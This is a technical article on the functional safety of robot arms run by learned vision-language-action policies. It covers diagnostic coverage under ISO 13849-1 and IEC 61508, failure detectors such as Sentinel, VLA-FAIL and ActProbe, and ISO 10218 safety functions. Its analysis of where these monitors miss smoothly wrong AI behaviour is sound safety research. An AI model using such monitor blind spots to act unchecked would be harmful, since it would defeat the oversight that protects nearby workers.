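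Agility's next model is supposed to work without them. The company unveiled the robot on 15 September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026) and plans to ship it in 2027 (Koetsier, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, 2026). An onboard NVIDIA computer will detect people so that the robot can keep a safe distance. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that an NVIDIA laboratory will help check the safety software and AI components before a third party carries out the final certification.

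That design could make a neural network the source of a safety signal. If the neural network misses a person, the safety protocol will still deliver "nobody nearby" on time and with a valid checksum. Certification will therefore have to cover how often the neural network misses people, which the protocol's error figures don't include.

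## What diagnostic coverage can be claimed for these checks?

Safety standards rate a check by its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures it detects. A simple watchdog usually counts as 60%, and one that also monitors the order of the program's steps as 90% or more. These figures apply to failures of the equipment under test, so they don't cover a learned policy that runs correctly but sends the arm to the wrong place.

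### The formula and its four levels

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, the German accident insurers' guide to ISO 13849-1, give the formula:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

A failure is dangerous if it could stop the safety function from working. A contactor, the heavy relay that switches a motor's power, fails dangerously when it welds shut, because the safety controller can no longer cut the power with it. Sticking open is a safe failure because the arm just stops, so it is left out of the formula. If contactors of this type weld shut 100 times in a billion hours and a feedback contact reveals 90 of those failures, the coverage is 90%.

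ISO 13849-1 has four levels:

| Level | Coverage | Dangerous failures that stay undetected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 60% | More than 40% |
| Low | 60% to below 90% | More than 10%, up to 40% |
| Medium | 90% to below 99% | More than 1%, up to 10% |
| High | 99% or more | 1% or less |

The steps look uneven because the risk depends on the share of failures that go undetected. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts that share from 10% to 1%. The standard's simplified method rounds coverage down to the bottom of its level, so 80% counts as 60%.

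### Values for watchdogs and plausibility checks

Designers rarely calculate coverage from failure rates. They usually look it up in a table of typical measures. Hauke and colleagues list these values from the 2015 edition of the standard, among others:

| Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Watchdog that monitors time only | 60% |
| Watchdog that monitors time and program order | 90% |
| Test that the watchdog itself responds, for example at start-up | 90% |
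| Processor self-test by software | 60% to 90% |
| Monitoring of response time or the range of an analogue signal | 60% |
| Plausibility check without a dynamic test | 0% to 99% |
| Plausibility check with a dynamic test | 90% or 99% |

In a dynamic test, the system changes a signal on purpose and checks that the other signals follow. Without one, the check depends on the application to change the signal. For example, a controller might compare two position sensors on the same joint. If one sticks while the arm is holding a bracket still, the readings agree and the fault stays hidden until the arm moves. The fault would show up within seconds on an arm that moves all day, but it could stay hidden for hours on one that mostly waits.

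The limits on setpoints probably fit the entry for plausibility checks without a dynamic test. That entry gives a range of 0% to 99%, so the designer has to work out the actual coverage. This is usually done with a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists every way each component can fail, how often each failure occurs, and whether the check would detect it.

The general standard IEC 61508-2 allows higher coverage claims for watchdogs. According to Analog Devices, a designer can claim at most low coverage for a plain timeout, medium for a windowed watchdog, and high for monitoring both timing and program order. A watchdog that monitors both therefore counts as 90% under the other standard and up to 99% under IEC 61508-2, a tenfold difference in undetected failures. This may be partly because the IEC value covers only program sequence faults, which are one of several kinds of fault a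 computer can have.

The IEC table has no entry for a challenge-response watchdog. For designs outside the table, Analog Devices says that only fault insertion testing can validate a claim. Engineers cause faults on purpose and count how many the watchdog detects. If it detects all of them, the number of faults needed for 95% confidence follows from:

coverageⁿ = 0.05

The calculation gives 29 faults for a claim of 90% coverage and 299 for a claim of 99%. It works only if the engineers pick faults in the proportions in which they occur, because a test with 299 unplugged cables, for example, would prove very little about memory errors.

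The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 kept the four levels but tightened some conditions for Category 2, in which a single channel carries out the safety function and separate equipment tests that channel. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025) explain the changes in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, the new German edition of the guide. Every block in the channel now needs at least low coverage, so a well-tested block can no longer make up for an untested one. The test equipment may fail dangerously at most twice as often as the channel it tests, a rule that used to apply only to the simplified method. Hauke and colleagues also recommend that, where a person has to start a test, the safety controller should check that it happens. If the test is overdue, the controller should first give a warning and later bring the machine to a safe state.

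### What a check must do to earn its value

According to the 2019 guide, a test is effective only if it is independent of what it tests, meaning that one fault must not disable both. A separate watchdog chip comes much closer to this independence than a finiteness check inside the policy program.

Detection also has to lead to a safe state in time. In the guide's example, a test that finds a contactor welded shut has 0% coverage because the machine has no other way to stop the dangerous movement. A watchdog would usually get 0% too if it only switched on a lamp when it detected that the policy had stopped, or if its timeout were so long that the arm could reach the worker's hand before the timer ran out. The standard does accept a warning in some Category 2 systems up to PL c, if the machine can't reach a safe state.

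Tests must also run often enough. Under the standard, a test rate of 100 times the demand rate is sufficient for Category 2, where a demand is any occasion when the safety function has to act. If the arm has to stop for the worker's hand once a minute, the test should run every 0.6 seconds. At 25 times the demand rate, or every 2.4 seconds, the probability of failure is about 10% higher. A known-answer test that runs once a minute is much less frequent than either rate. The frequency doesn't matter if the test runs at each demand and the machine reaches a safe state before anyone is in danger.

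For programmable electronics, claiming more than 60% diagnostic coverage for the logic requires measures that provide at least 60% coverage for each of the changeable memory, the fixed memory and the processor, so a good watchdog isn't enough by itself. On a policy computer, this requirement would presumably also apply to the graphics processor and its many gigabytes of memory.

Even a watchdog that met every condition might add nothing to a safety rating. Diagnostic coverage applies to the parts of a safety function, such as a sensor, a safety controller or a contactor. The policy computer normally isn't part of a safety function, so the coverage of its watchdog isn't used to calculate a performance level.

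### Why the formula does not fit a wrong policy

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time, for instance when a part wears out, and engineers can measure its rate over many identical parts. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacture or use of the system, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone removes that cause. The coverage formula divides one failure rate by another, and the method in ISO 13849-1 uses component failure rates and assumes they stay constant over a 20-year service life.

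When a policy is wrong, no component is broken. Suppose a policy learned from recordings of bare hands and mistakes a grey work glove for the tray. The processor still does every calculation correctly. A new computer would make the same mistake, and so would every other robot with the same policy.

A second copy of the policy wouldn't help either, because both copies would output the same wrong target. The 2019 guide gives programming errors in identical software as an example of a common cause, meaning one that disables both channels of a redundant system at once. ISO 13849-1 assumes that no more than 2% of dangerous failures have a common cause, and at 10% a second channel adds almost no benefit. Two copies of one network would share close to 100% of their learned mistakes.

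Engineers can count how often a policy fails, but the rate depends on the scenes it encounters as much as on the policy. Suppose it fails in one handover in 1,000 with bare hands and one in 20 with gloves. If workers wear gloves in 1% of handovers, the policy fails about 1.5 times in 1,000. If they wear gloves in half of handovers, as they might on a cold morning, the same policy on the same computer fails 25.5 times in 1,000, about 17 times as often.

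Checks can also help against systematic failures. A watchdog reacts the same way whether a program hangs because of a coding error or a defective chip. But the calculated probability of failure includes only random failures, so Hauke and colleagues call it a theoretical value that can't be used to infer how often accidents happen.

According to the 2025 edition, software fails only through systematic faults. ISO 13849-1 therefore deals with it through the development process instead of a failure rate. Programmers write a specification, someone else reviews it, and testers compare each stage with the one before. This process is difficult to apply to a learned policy. Nobody specified which patterns of pixels count as a hand, so a reviewer has nothing to check the network's weights against.

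A fault in the policy computer's memory is different because it can have a measurable rate. A draft revision of ISO 13849-2, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026), adds guidance on soft errors (temporary bit errors that leave the hardware undamaged) and on including their rate in the calculation. This approach would suit a flipped bit that turns a joint angle into NaN, but not the mistake with the glove.

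### Standards for functions that use AI

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses systems that work as built and are still unsafe. It calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. In the example, the policy's poor recognition of gloved hands is the insufficiency and the grey glove is the triggering condition. The developer searches for such conditions, improves the function or restricts its use, and tests it in further scenes until the remaining risk is acceptable. The result is an argument about scenes and risks rather than a percentage from a table. The standard doesn't cover workbenches, but a robot maker could borrow the method.

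ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI in road vehicles and includes a chapter on applying ISO 26262, the car industry's counterpart to IEC 61508. *ISO/PAS 8800道路车辆安全与人工智能认证* (天天值得买, 2026) briefly describes the document as dealing with functional insufficiencies, systematic failures and random hardware failures, so a single coverage figure would mix all three.

The closest document for robots is a technical report with the number TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet:

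- AI carries out the safety function, as when a neural network detects people so that a robot can keep its distance.
- A safety function without AI protects people from equipment that AI controls, as when a rated speed limit stops an arm that follows a learned policy.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

A technical report contains no requirements, but its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of Part 1 covers requirements for the same three uses. Part 3, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft in spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Anyone citing TS 22440 in a safety case should first check which parts ISO and IEC have published.

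Work on figures for AI has only just begun. In September 2026, China's standards authority approved a project for an international standard on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and US experts (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*). Li Bo of the Chinese research institute for automotive standards said that automated driving may have at most one incident in 10,000 hours of operation, and that the standard should divide this allowance among AI subsystems in different scenarios. One in 10,000 hours is also the upper limit for PL a, the lowest performance level, although the two figures measure different things. Dividing the allowance by scenario makes sense because a policy that is safe with bare hands may not be safe with gloves.

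### The same checks on better hardware

Suppose an engineer ignores these objections and calculates a coverage figure for the whole policy computer, counting events instead of component failures. In 1,000 hours of operation there are 100 dangerous events. The policy hangs 70 times, produces invalid values 20 times and sends confidently wrong commands 10 times. The watchdog and the finiteness check catch every hang and every invalid value but none of the wrong commands. The company then buys a better computer, which hangs and produces invalid values a tenth as often. (All the numbers are invented.)

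| In 1,000 hours | Old computer | Better computer |
|---|---|---|
| Hangs, all caught | 70 | 7 |
| Invalid values, all caught | 20 | 2 |
| Confidently wrong commands, none caught | 10 | 10 |
| All dangerous events | 100 | 19 |
| Coverage | 90% | 47% |
| Events that get through | 10 | 10 |

The coverage falls from medium to none on the standard's scale, although the checks are the same and the worker is in no more danger. A worse computer, with 800 hangs and 200 invalid values, would raise the coverage to just over 99%, the highest level.

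Coverage also depends on which events the engineer calls dangerous. If the arm was already at rest during 50 of the 70 hangs on the old computer, those hangs were arguably safe and don't belong in the calculation. Excluding them leaves 50 events, of which the checks caught 40, so coverage drops to 80%.

ISO 13849-1 has a milder version of this problem. When a safety function has several blocks, the standard weights the coverage of each by its failure rate:

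average coverage = sum of (failure rate × coverage) / sum of failure rates

Suppose one block has 100 dangerous failures in 1,000 years and a coverage of 99%, and a second has 25 and a coverage of 60%. The average coverage is 91.2%. If a better part reduces the first block's failures to 80, the average falls to 89.7%, even though undetected failures fall from 11 to 10.8 in 1,000 years. The coverage level drops from medium to low, so the simplified method uses 60% instead of 90%, and the calculated probability of failure rises. Hauke and colleagues describe this paradox and attribute it to the coarse scale of coverage levels. Their institute's free software, SISTEMA, largely avoids it by using intermediate values.

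A finer scale works there because the standard never uses coverage alone. It combines the figure with the structure of the system and the failure rates of its parts, so a better part still improves the result. A bare statement that a policy's checks have "90% coverage" lacks that other half. The quantity that matters to the worker is:

undetected dangerous events per hour = dangerous events per hour × (1 − coverage)

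In the invented example, this rate is 0.01 an hour with either computer. Readers therefore can't interpret a coverage figure for a policy computer without knowing the mix of failures behind it. An engineer reporting how well the checks work should give the number of failures of each kind and how many of each the checks missed.

### When a policy needs no coverage figure

An engineer could object that nobody calculates the coverage of the checks on an ordinary robot program either, even though such programs contain mistakes. The designer assumes the program may command anything and relies on independent safety functions for all risk reduction. Only the components of those functions (sensors, safety controllers and contactors) then need a coverage figure, and the tables work well for them. This approach is the second of the three uses in TR 5469.

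The calculation in ISO 13849-1 supports this argument because, except in Category 2, the number of demands has a negligible effect on a safety function's calculated probability of failure. For example, a bad policy that triggers a rated Category 3 speed limit fifty times a day doesn't change the limit's performance level.

The argument is convincing for an arm behind a fence whose gate cuts the power when opened, because the policy can put the bracket anywhere inside the fence without reaching a person. At a shared bench, the argument holds only under stricter conditions. Every movement that could injure the worker must change something that a safety function measures. Limits on speed and position are not enough, because they allow a slow movement towards the worker's face inside the permitted box. The safety functions must also stay active while the policy controls the arm, which on Franka's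 arms requires a recent software version. They must not take their inputs or limits from the policy computer, and the stop itself must not hurt anyone.

The designer must also not give the policy's checks any credit in the risk assessment. If a safety function that needs PL d is reduced to PL c on the grounds that the watchdog and plausibility checks already remove 90% of the dangerous events, the safety case depends on that 90%. In the invented example, the 90% includes none of the confidently wrong commands, so the weaker safety function would have to handle as many of them as before.

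## How much of a policy's wrong behaviour shows in its commands?

Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk do not catch a smooth movement to the wrong place. Software can detect some failures by comparing successive action chunks, because a failing policy often changes its plan from one inference to the next. A policy that keeps to one wrong plan is much harder to detect from its commands. In published experiments, monitors that use only the commands have flagged anywhere from none to all of the failed runs, depending on the policy, the task and the kind of failure.

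Researchers usually report a detection rate (the share of failed runs that the monitor flagged) and a false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs that it flagged).

### Sentinel's consistency score

Agia and colleagues, who separated erratic failures from steady ones in 2024, built a monitor named Sentinel with a different detector for each.

The detector for erratic failures works on the overlap between successive action chunks. It draws many sample chunks at each inference, because two single chunks can differ by chance, and measures the statistical distance between the old set and the new set. It adds up these distances over the run:

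score = distance(inference 1, inference 2) + distance(inference 2, inference 3) + …

Agia and colleagues call this a consistency score, although a high value means the policy is inconsistent. Because the score is a running total, it detects both a policy that wavers slightly all the time and one that wavers badly a few times. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold that 95% of successful runs stay below.

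If the policy mistakes the worker's face for the open palm, each new chunk continues along the old path, so every distance is close to zero and the total stays as low as in a good handover. The score measures whether the plans agree and doesn't take into account where they lead.

Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check for steady failures. The model receives a video of the run so far, a task description and the elapsed time, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2024 experiments, took an average of 14 seconds to reply. Agia and colleagues argue that steady failures need no urgent intervention. That is reasonable for a stalled arm, but an arm moving at 0.25 metres a second could carry the bracket 3.5 metres in that time.

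The detection rates differ greatly by type of failure:

| Failed runs | Consistency score alone | With the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic, closing a box in simulation | 99% | 100% |
| Mostly steady, closing a box or covering an object in simulation | 44% | 93% |
| Pushing a chair with a real robot (10 failed runs) | 80% | 100% |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate was 6% for the score alone and 13% with the video model. The 44% may overstate how well the score detects steady failures, because some of the runs it caught could have been erratic, though the test conditions mainly produced steady failures.

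The score also works less well when a policy replans often. In a simulated task with a T-shaped block, it detected 95% of failures when the policy executed 8 actions between inferences, 78% with 4 actions and 61% with 2. The scene changes little in two actions, so even a failing policy produces similar plans each time. But frequent replanning also allows a shorter watchdog timeout, so the designer has to trade a shorter timeout against better failure detection.

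A running total also has the weakness of growing with time. If successful runs end when the task is done and failed runs continue to the time limit, run length alone may trigger some alarms.

### Comparing single plans and reading the network's features

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoided this problem by letting every run continue to the time limit, even after a success. They also dropped the repeated sampling, which is too slow for a large VLA in real time. Their monitor, VLA-FAIL, compares the gripper positions in a single old chunk with those in a single new one:

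mismatch = average of (|old position − new position| / range of the new plan)

The average covers all overlapping actions and the three directions in space. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest positions in each direction, with a fixed minimum so that the score doesn't become very large when the arm is nearly still. A disagreement of 1 centimetre counts as 0.5 when the gripper is lowering the bracket by 2 centimetres, but 0.05 when it is carrying the bracket 20 centimetres.

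Successful policies also change their plans occasionally, so VLA-FAIL smooths the result:

score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × new mismatch

The smoothing delays the alarm. If the mismatch jumps from zero to a high value and stays there, the score takes seven inferences to get halfway to that value, which is 3.5 seconds at two inferences a second.

VLA-FAIL's other detector reads the network's features, the numbers in the last layer before the output, and measures how unusual they are compared with the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together:

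squared distance = (features − mean)ᵀ × covariance⁻¹ × (features − mean)

With a single feature, this distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If the feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 8 gives a squared distance of 9. The tested policies start from random noise, and different noise would also change the features, so the detector always uses the same noise. It calculates a distance for each action position in the chunk and keeps the largest.

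The monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. Together, the two detectors added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each inference, but preparing the feature statistics took about an hour for one task.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on six tasks with a real arm. They planned for about 80 runs per task and policy, and the actual numbers ranged from 62 to 235. In many runs they moved or replaced objects to make the policies fail. These are the results for X-VLA, with thresholds set from 20 successful runs per task:

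| Task | Caught by plan mismatch | Caught by unusual features | Caught by either | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 47% | 7% | 52% | 0% |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 40% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| Put one cup into another | 94% | 44% | 96% | 8% |
| Move a carrot in a toy kitchen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Stack two T-shaped objects | 89% | 87% | 89% | 0% |
| Put the named cup in a toy mixer | 90% | 89% | 92% | 17% |

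According to Seligmann and colleagues, comparing plans works best when an unfamiliar scene makes the robot move quickly and jerkily. The feature detector tends to do better when a policy repeats a failed attempt endlessly or falls back on a default motion that doesn't fit the scene.

The monitor did less well with π0.5. It caught 33% of the failures in the mixer task and 69% in the drawer task, where it also raised a false alarm in a third of the successful runs. The small number of calibration runs is partly to blame. A common method sorts the scores of the successful runs from lowest to highest and picks the threshold by rank:

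rank = (number of successful runs + 1) × (1 − false-alarm target), rounded up

With 20 runs and a target of 5%, the rank is 20, so the threshold is the highest score. Seligmann and colleagues warn that one odd but successful run can then make the detector far too insensitive.

They also tested Sentinel's consistency score, with 32 samples per inference. For X-VLA, it caught every failure in the cup task and none in the other five. In simulation, they used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the tasks of the LIBERO benchmark to test how well policies generalise. They rated the method there on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and detection rate, where 1 is perfect. It averaged 1.00 for X-VLA but 0.45 for π0.5, so a good result with one policy is weak evidence that the method will work with another.

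Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures where the actions and features both stay consistent, such as when a policy stops confidently or ignores an instruction. They conclude that a robot near people can't rely on the monitor alone for safety.

### ActProbe's two signals

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, argue that the commands are enough to detect failures early, without images, repeated sampling or access to the network. Their detector, ActProbe, calculates two numbers at each inference:

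- disagreement = mean squared difference between the overlapping actions of the last two chunks
- magnitude = √(sum of the squares of all values in the current chunk)

A command's magnitude is useful because a policy that is making progress usually commands small, smooth movements, while oversized corrections often precede a failure. This works for commands that describe a change in position, but the magnitude of an absolute position command mostly reflects where the arm is.

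A small neural network with about 24,000 parameters estimates the probability of failure from the history of these numbers, the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit, and an encoded description of the task. Huang and colleagues trained it on 50 runs per task, including both successful and failed ones.

The early-detection test used the highest score in the first quarter of each run. Its results are given as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. On simulated tasks that were not in the training data, ActProbe reached 71.4% to 76.3% with four policies. The strongest competing detector, which reads network features, averaged nine points less.

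ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But a detector running on a robot needs a threshold, and ROC-AUC doesn't show how many failures the detector would catch at an acceptable number of false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also tested ActProbe, which they had trained only in simulation, on a real humanoid robot that picked up a pear or a milk carton. They counted a run as correct if the detector raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 runs, and two other detectors were correct in 5 and 1. This is a poor result, although they present it as a successful transfer to a real robot. If one detector always raised an alarm and another never did, at least one of the two would have been correct in 12 or more runs.

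### A 15% false-alarm target in production

By default, ActProbe's threshold allows alarms in up to 15% of successful runs. At one handover a minute, the arm at the bench makes 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the detector could raise about 72 false alarms.

Most alarms would also be false if the policy rarely failed. Suppose, to use two invented numbers, that it fails in 1% of handovers and the detector catches 80% of those failures. In 1,000 handovers, the detector would catch 8 of the 10 failures and raise up to 149 false alarms, so about 19 out of 20 alarms could be false. An operator who had to inspect the arm after every alarm would probably soon stop looking carefully.

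Limiting false alarms to one per shift requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. By the rank formula, calibration then needs at least 479 successful runs, and the threshold would again be the highest score among them. A higher threshold also catches fewer failures. A high false-alarm rate is easier to accept if an alarm only slows the arm for a second or makes the policy replan.

The 15% limit also depends on the robot's work resembling the calibration runs. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of threshold to their own detector in 14 simulated experiments. On tasks from the training set, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in 57% to 71% of the experiments, depending on the target. On new tasks, it did so in at most 21%. Their own calibration method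 gives no threshold when the data can't support the requested rates, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. An engineer who gives the robot a new part to handle should measure the false-alarm rate again.

### Are commands enough?

ActProbe uses more information than Sentinel's command-based score, which may explain why Huang and colleagues' argument seems to contradict Sentinel's result. That score caught only 44% of mostly steady failures. It measures only disagreement, and Agia and colleagues set its threshold using successful runs alone. ActProbe has learned from failed runs, and it combines disagreement with magnitude, elapsed time and the task description. It could learn, for example, that an arm still making large movements late in a pick-and-place task has usually missed the object, even if its plans agree perfectly.

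ActProbe relies heavily on the task description. For tasks that involve opening doors and drawers, its ROC-AUC was 83.0% with the correct description, 70.6% in a version without descriptions, and 49.1% with the description of a different kind of task. The detector therefore works from "commands alone" only in the sense that it needs no images.

Elapsed time may also have made the test easier. If successful runs ended as soon as the task was done, the first quarter of a failed run lasted longer than the first quarter of a successful one. A detector could then tell some failed runs from successful ones by elapsed time.

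ActProbe can't distinguish between two runs in which it receives the same inputs, however much data it is trained on. Suppose the worker's palm is at the end of the path in one handover, and in another the worker has bent down and their face is there. If this difference doesn't affect the policy's output, the policy sends the same commands at the same times, and ActProbe must give both runs the same score. The mistake shows in the commands only if the changed scene alters them, perhaps by causing a pause or a large correction.

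So both findings can be true, because many failures leave traces in the commands and a trained detector finds more of them than a simple comparison of plans does. Neither shows that a policy that is smoothly and steadily wrong leaves any trace.

### Alarms before the mistake

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini, a vision-language model, to mark the moment in videos of failed runs when each mistake became apparent. They then retested several detectors, counting only alarms raised at or before that moment.

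They plotted the share of failures caught in time against the false-alarm rate, up to a rate of 40%, and converted the area under the curve to a score from 0 to 100. Raising alarms at random at the very start of each run would score 20. These are the scores on new tasks in simulation:

| Detector | Main input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | Commands, elapsed time and task description | 14 to 30 |
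| Sentinel's consistency score | Sampled commands | 18 to 36 |
| SAFE-LSTM, an earlier learned detector | Network features | 30 to 51 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues' detector | Network features | 39 to 48 |

In these tests, the commands gave little warning before the mistake, and sometimes less than random alarms would have. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their own detector only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, because they reasoned that later data would teach it to recognise failures that had already happened. Even so, it scored only 26 on new tasks with a real arm.

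Podolinsky and colleagues were promoting a rival detector and adapted the others to their own data, so the comparison isn't neutral. The times also depend on Gemini's judgement of the videos. But the results help explain how ActProbe can have a respectable ROC-AUC and still be of limited use for preventing mistakes. A score can be higher on average in failed runs without crossing a sensible threshold in time.

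In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained a detector on network features, but without marking when each failure began. They trained it so that the highest score in a failed run would exceed the highest score in a successful one, which lets the detector learn for itself which moments reveal a failure. They report balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm) up to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier detector of this type.

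The comparison also included simpler measures of uncertainty for OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that chooses its actions from a fixed set of values. One was entropy, which is high when the policy gives many actions a similar probability. On long tasks from LIBERO, these measures separated failures from successes with a balanced accuracy of 49% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. OpenVLA was therefore about as certain of its actions when it failed as when it succeeded.

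### Policies that carry on with the wrong task

Steady wrong behaviour is more common in some tests than in others. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted 1,258 failures of the policy GR00T on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with many unfamiliar tasks. In 37% of them, the robot handled the wrong object, and in another 12% it took the right object to the wrong place. A robot can make either mistake without hesitating. On their real arm, handling the wrong object accounted for only 1% of the failures and poor grasps for 57%.

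Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, produced a clear case of a policy competently doing the wrong thing. They used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so only the instruction determines which task the robot should do. They told OpenVLA not to do one of the tasks, such as putting the bowl on the stove.

When instructed not to do a task, OpenVLA carried it out in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled without completing any task in the other 25. With ordinary instructions, it completed 78% of its tasks. The word "not" had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out.

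A monitor based on the entropy of the actions flagged 21% of the runs in which OpenVLA did the forbidden task and 19% of those in which it stalled, so it was almost useless for distinguishing the two. Another monitor uses network features to predict whether the robot will succeed. Srivastava and Aqlan set it to raise an alarm when it predicted success at the forbidden task, but the alarm went off in only 7% of the runs in which OpenVLA did that task.

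Some of this behaviour looks like repeating a memorised task. When Srivastava and Aqlan combined familiar objects and places in new ways, OpenVLA carried out 5 of 24 runs by doing a similar task from its training instead. Asked to put the cream cheese on the stove, for instance, it put the bowl there. They cite earlier benchmark studies, including LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, as evidence that VLAs make too little use of language.

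They also changed the instruction partway through 285 runs. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in only 99 of them, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23. For these runs, Srivastava and Aqlan tested monitors that estimate which task the robot is pursuing and compare it with the current instruction:

| Monitor | Flagged when OpenVLA did not follow the new instruction |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the actions | 39% |
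| Success prediction from network features | 46% |
| Estimated task, from network features | 88% |
| Estimated task, from the image and the instruction | 85% |

The last monitor does about as well as the best one without access to the policy's network, so the comparison with the instruction seems to matter more than that access. At the bench, a separate program could similarly compare the object in the gripper with the one the worker asked for.

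However, such a monitor has to estimate the robot's task correctly. In the experiment with prohibitions, the monitor based on network features flagged all 120 runs, including the 25 in which OpenVLA obeyed the prohibition by stalling. The monitor was responding to the task named in the instruction, and searching the instruction for the word "not" would have worked as well.

The experiment covers one policy in one simulated scene, and none of the ten instructions OpenVLA was trained on for these tasks contained a negation. Other policies may handle prohibitions better. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction. That would require either a filter that can change or stop a command, or a safety function that doesn't depend on the policy.

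### Task failure and danger

Most of these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, which is a different question from whether it will hurt someone. All four combinations are possible at the bench:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The worker receives the bracket | The worker receives the bracket after it has scraped their face |
| Task not completed | The arm stops short of the worker's hand | The arm drops the bracket on the worker's foot |

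A failure detector tries to separate the two rows, while the worker's safety depends on the columns.

Agia and colleagues count a run as a failure only if the policy doesn't complete the task within the time limit. They point out that a policy can close a box successfully but damage its lids while doing so. They removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour from the data that set Sentinel's threshold, so that the detector would not treat that behaviour as normal. But in the test results, a run that closed the box and damaged it would still count as a success, and an alarm about the damage would count as a false alarm.

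The opposite case, a harmless failure, is common. Podolinsky and colleagues found that the robot was stuck or making no progress in 12% to 30% of failures, depending on the policy and the tasks. In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments, the robot could complete the task in every scene, so standing still always counted as a failure, although it is the right thing to do when a worker's hand is in the way.

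A detector can have a high detection rate and still miss the failures that matter most. For example, if most failed handovers are stalls, it can catch nearly all the failures but none of the movements towards the worker's face.

None of the detection rates in these experiments measures diagnostic coverage. Diagnostic coverage counts only dangerous failures in the parts of a safety function, while the experiments count all failed runs, in scenes that researchers often made difficult on purpose. Most of the experiments also count a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point in the run, even too late to stop the arm. Sentinel's 99% for erratic failures and VLA-FAIL's 100% in the toy kitchen therefore can't go into an ISO 13849-1 calculation as "high" coverage.

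An engineer who wants to know how well a detector protects people has to label the test runs differently. Each run needs one label for whether the robot completed the task, another for whether it did something dangerous, and the time the danger arose. An alarm should count only if it leaves the arm enough time to stop. If braking takes 0.3 seconds and the alarm comes 0.1 seconds before the bracket reaches the worker's face, most published tests would count the failure as detected, even though the bracket would still hit the worker.

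## What limits the harm when a wrong command looks right?

A confidently wrong command passes the checks on timing, format and smoothness, and a failure detector may flag it too late or not at all. Other equipment can still limit the harm without judging the command. It measures the arm's position, its speed and its distance from people, and stops the arm if any of these crosses a limit, whether the policy misread an image or misunderstood an instruction. The main gap is harm that these measurements can't detect, such as a light touch with a sharp edge.

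### What the safety functions in ISO 10218 measure

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause. The new edition describes more functions that watch measured motion, and it makes detailed rules for shared workspaces part of the standard. Each function stops some wrong commands and allows others:

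| Function | Stops | Allows |
|---|---|---|
| Speed monitoring | A fast swing towards the worker | The same movement at a permitted speed |
| Workspace limits | Carrying the bracket to the next bench | Any movement inside the permitted space |
| Monitored standstill | Arm movement while the worker takes the bracket | Opening the gripper too early |
| Separation monitoring | Moving towards a person the sensor has detected | Moving towards a person it has missed |
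| Force and pressure limiting | A hard push or squeeze | A spill of hot liquid |

Separation monitoring comes closest to stopping the slow movement towards the worker's face, because it slows or stops the arm whenever a person is too near. The distance it needs follows from how far both can move before the arm is at rest:

distance = reserve + person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + arm's speed × reaction time + arm's speed² / (2 × deceleration)

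*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reserve of 0.25 metres, a person approaching at 1.6 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. With those values, an arm approaching at 1 metre a second must start braking when the person is 1.48 metres away. The distance is still 0.70 metres at 0.25 metres a second, and even an arm that barely moves needs 0.49 metres, made up of the 0.25-metre reserve and the 0.24 metres the person covers during the reaction time.

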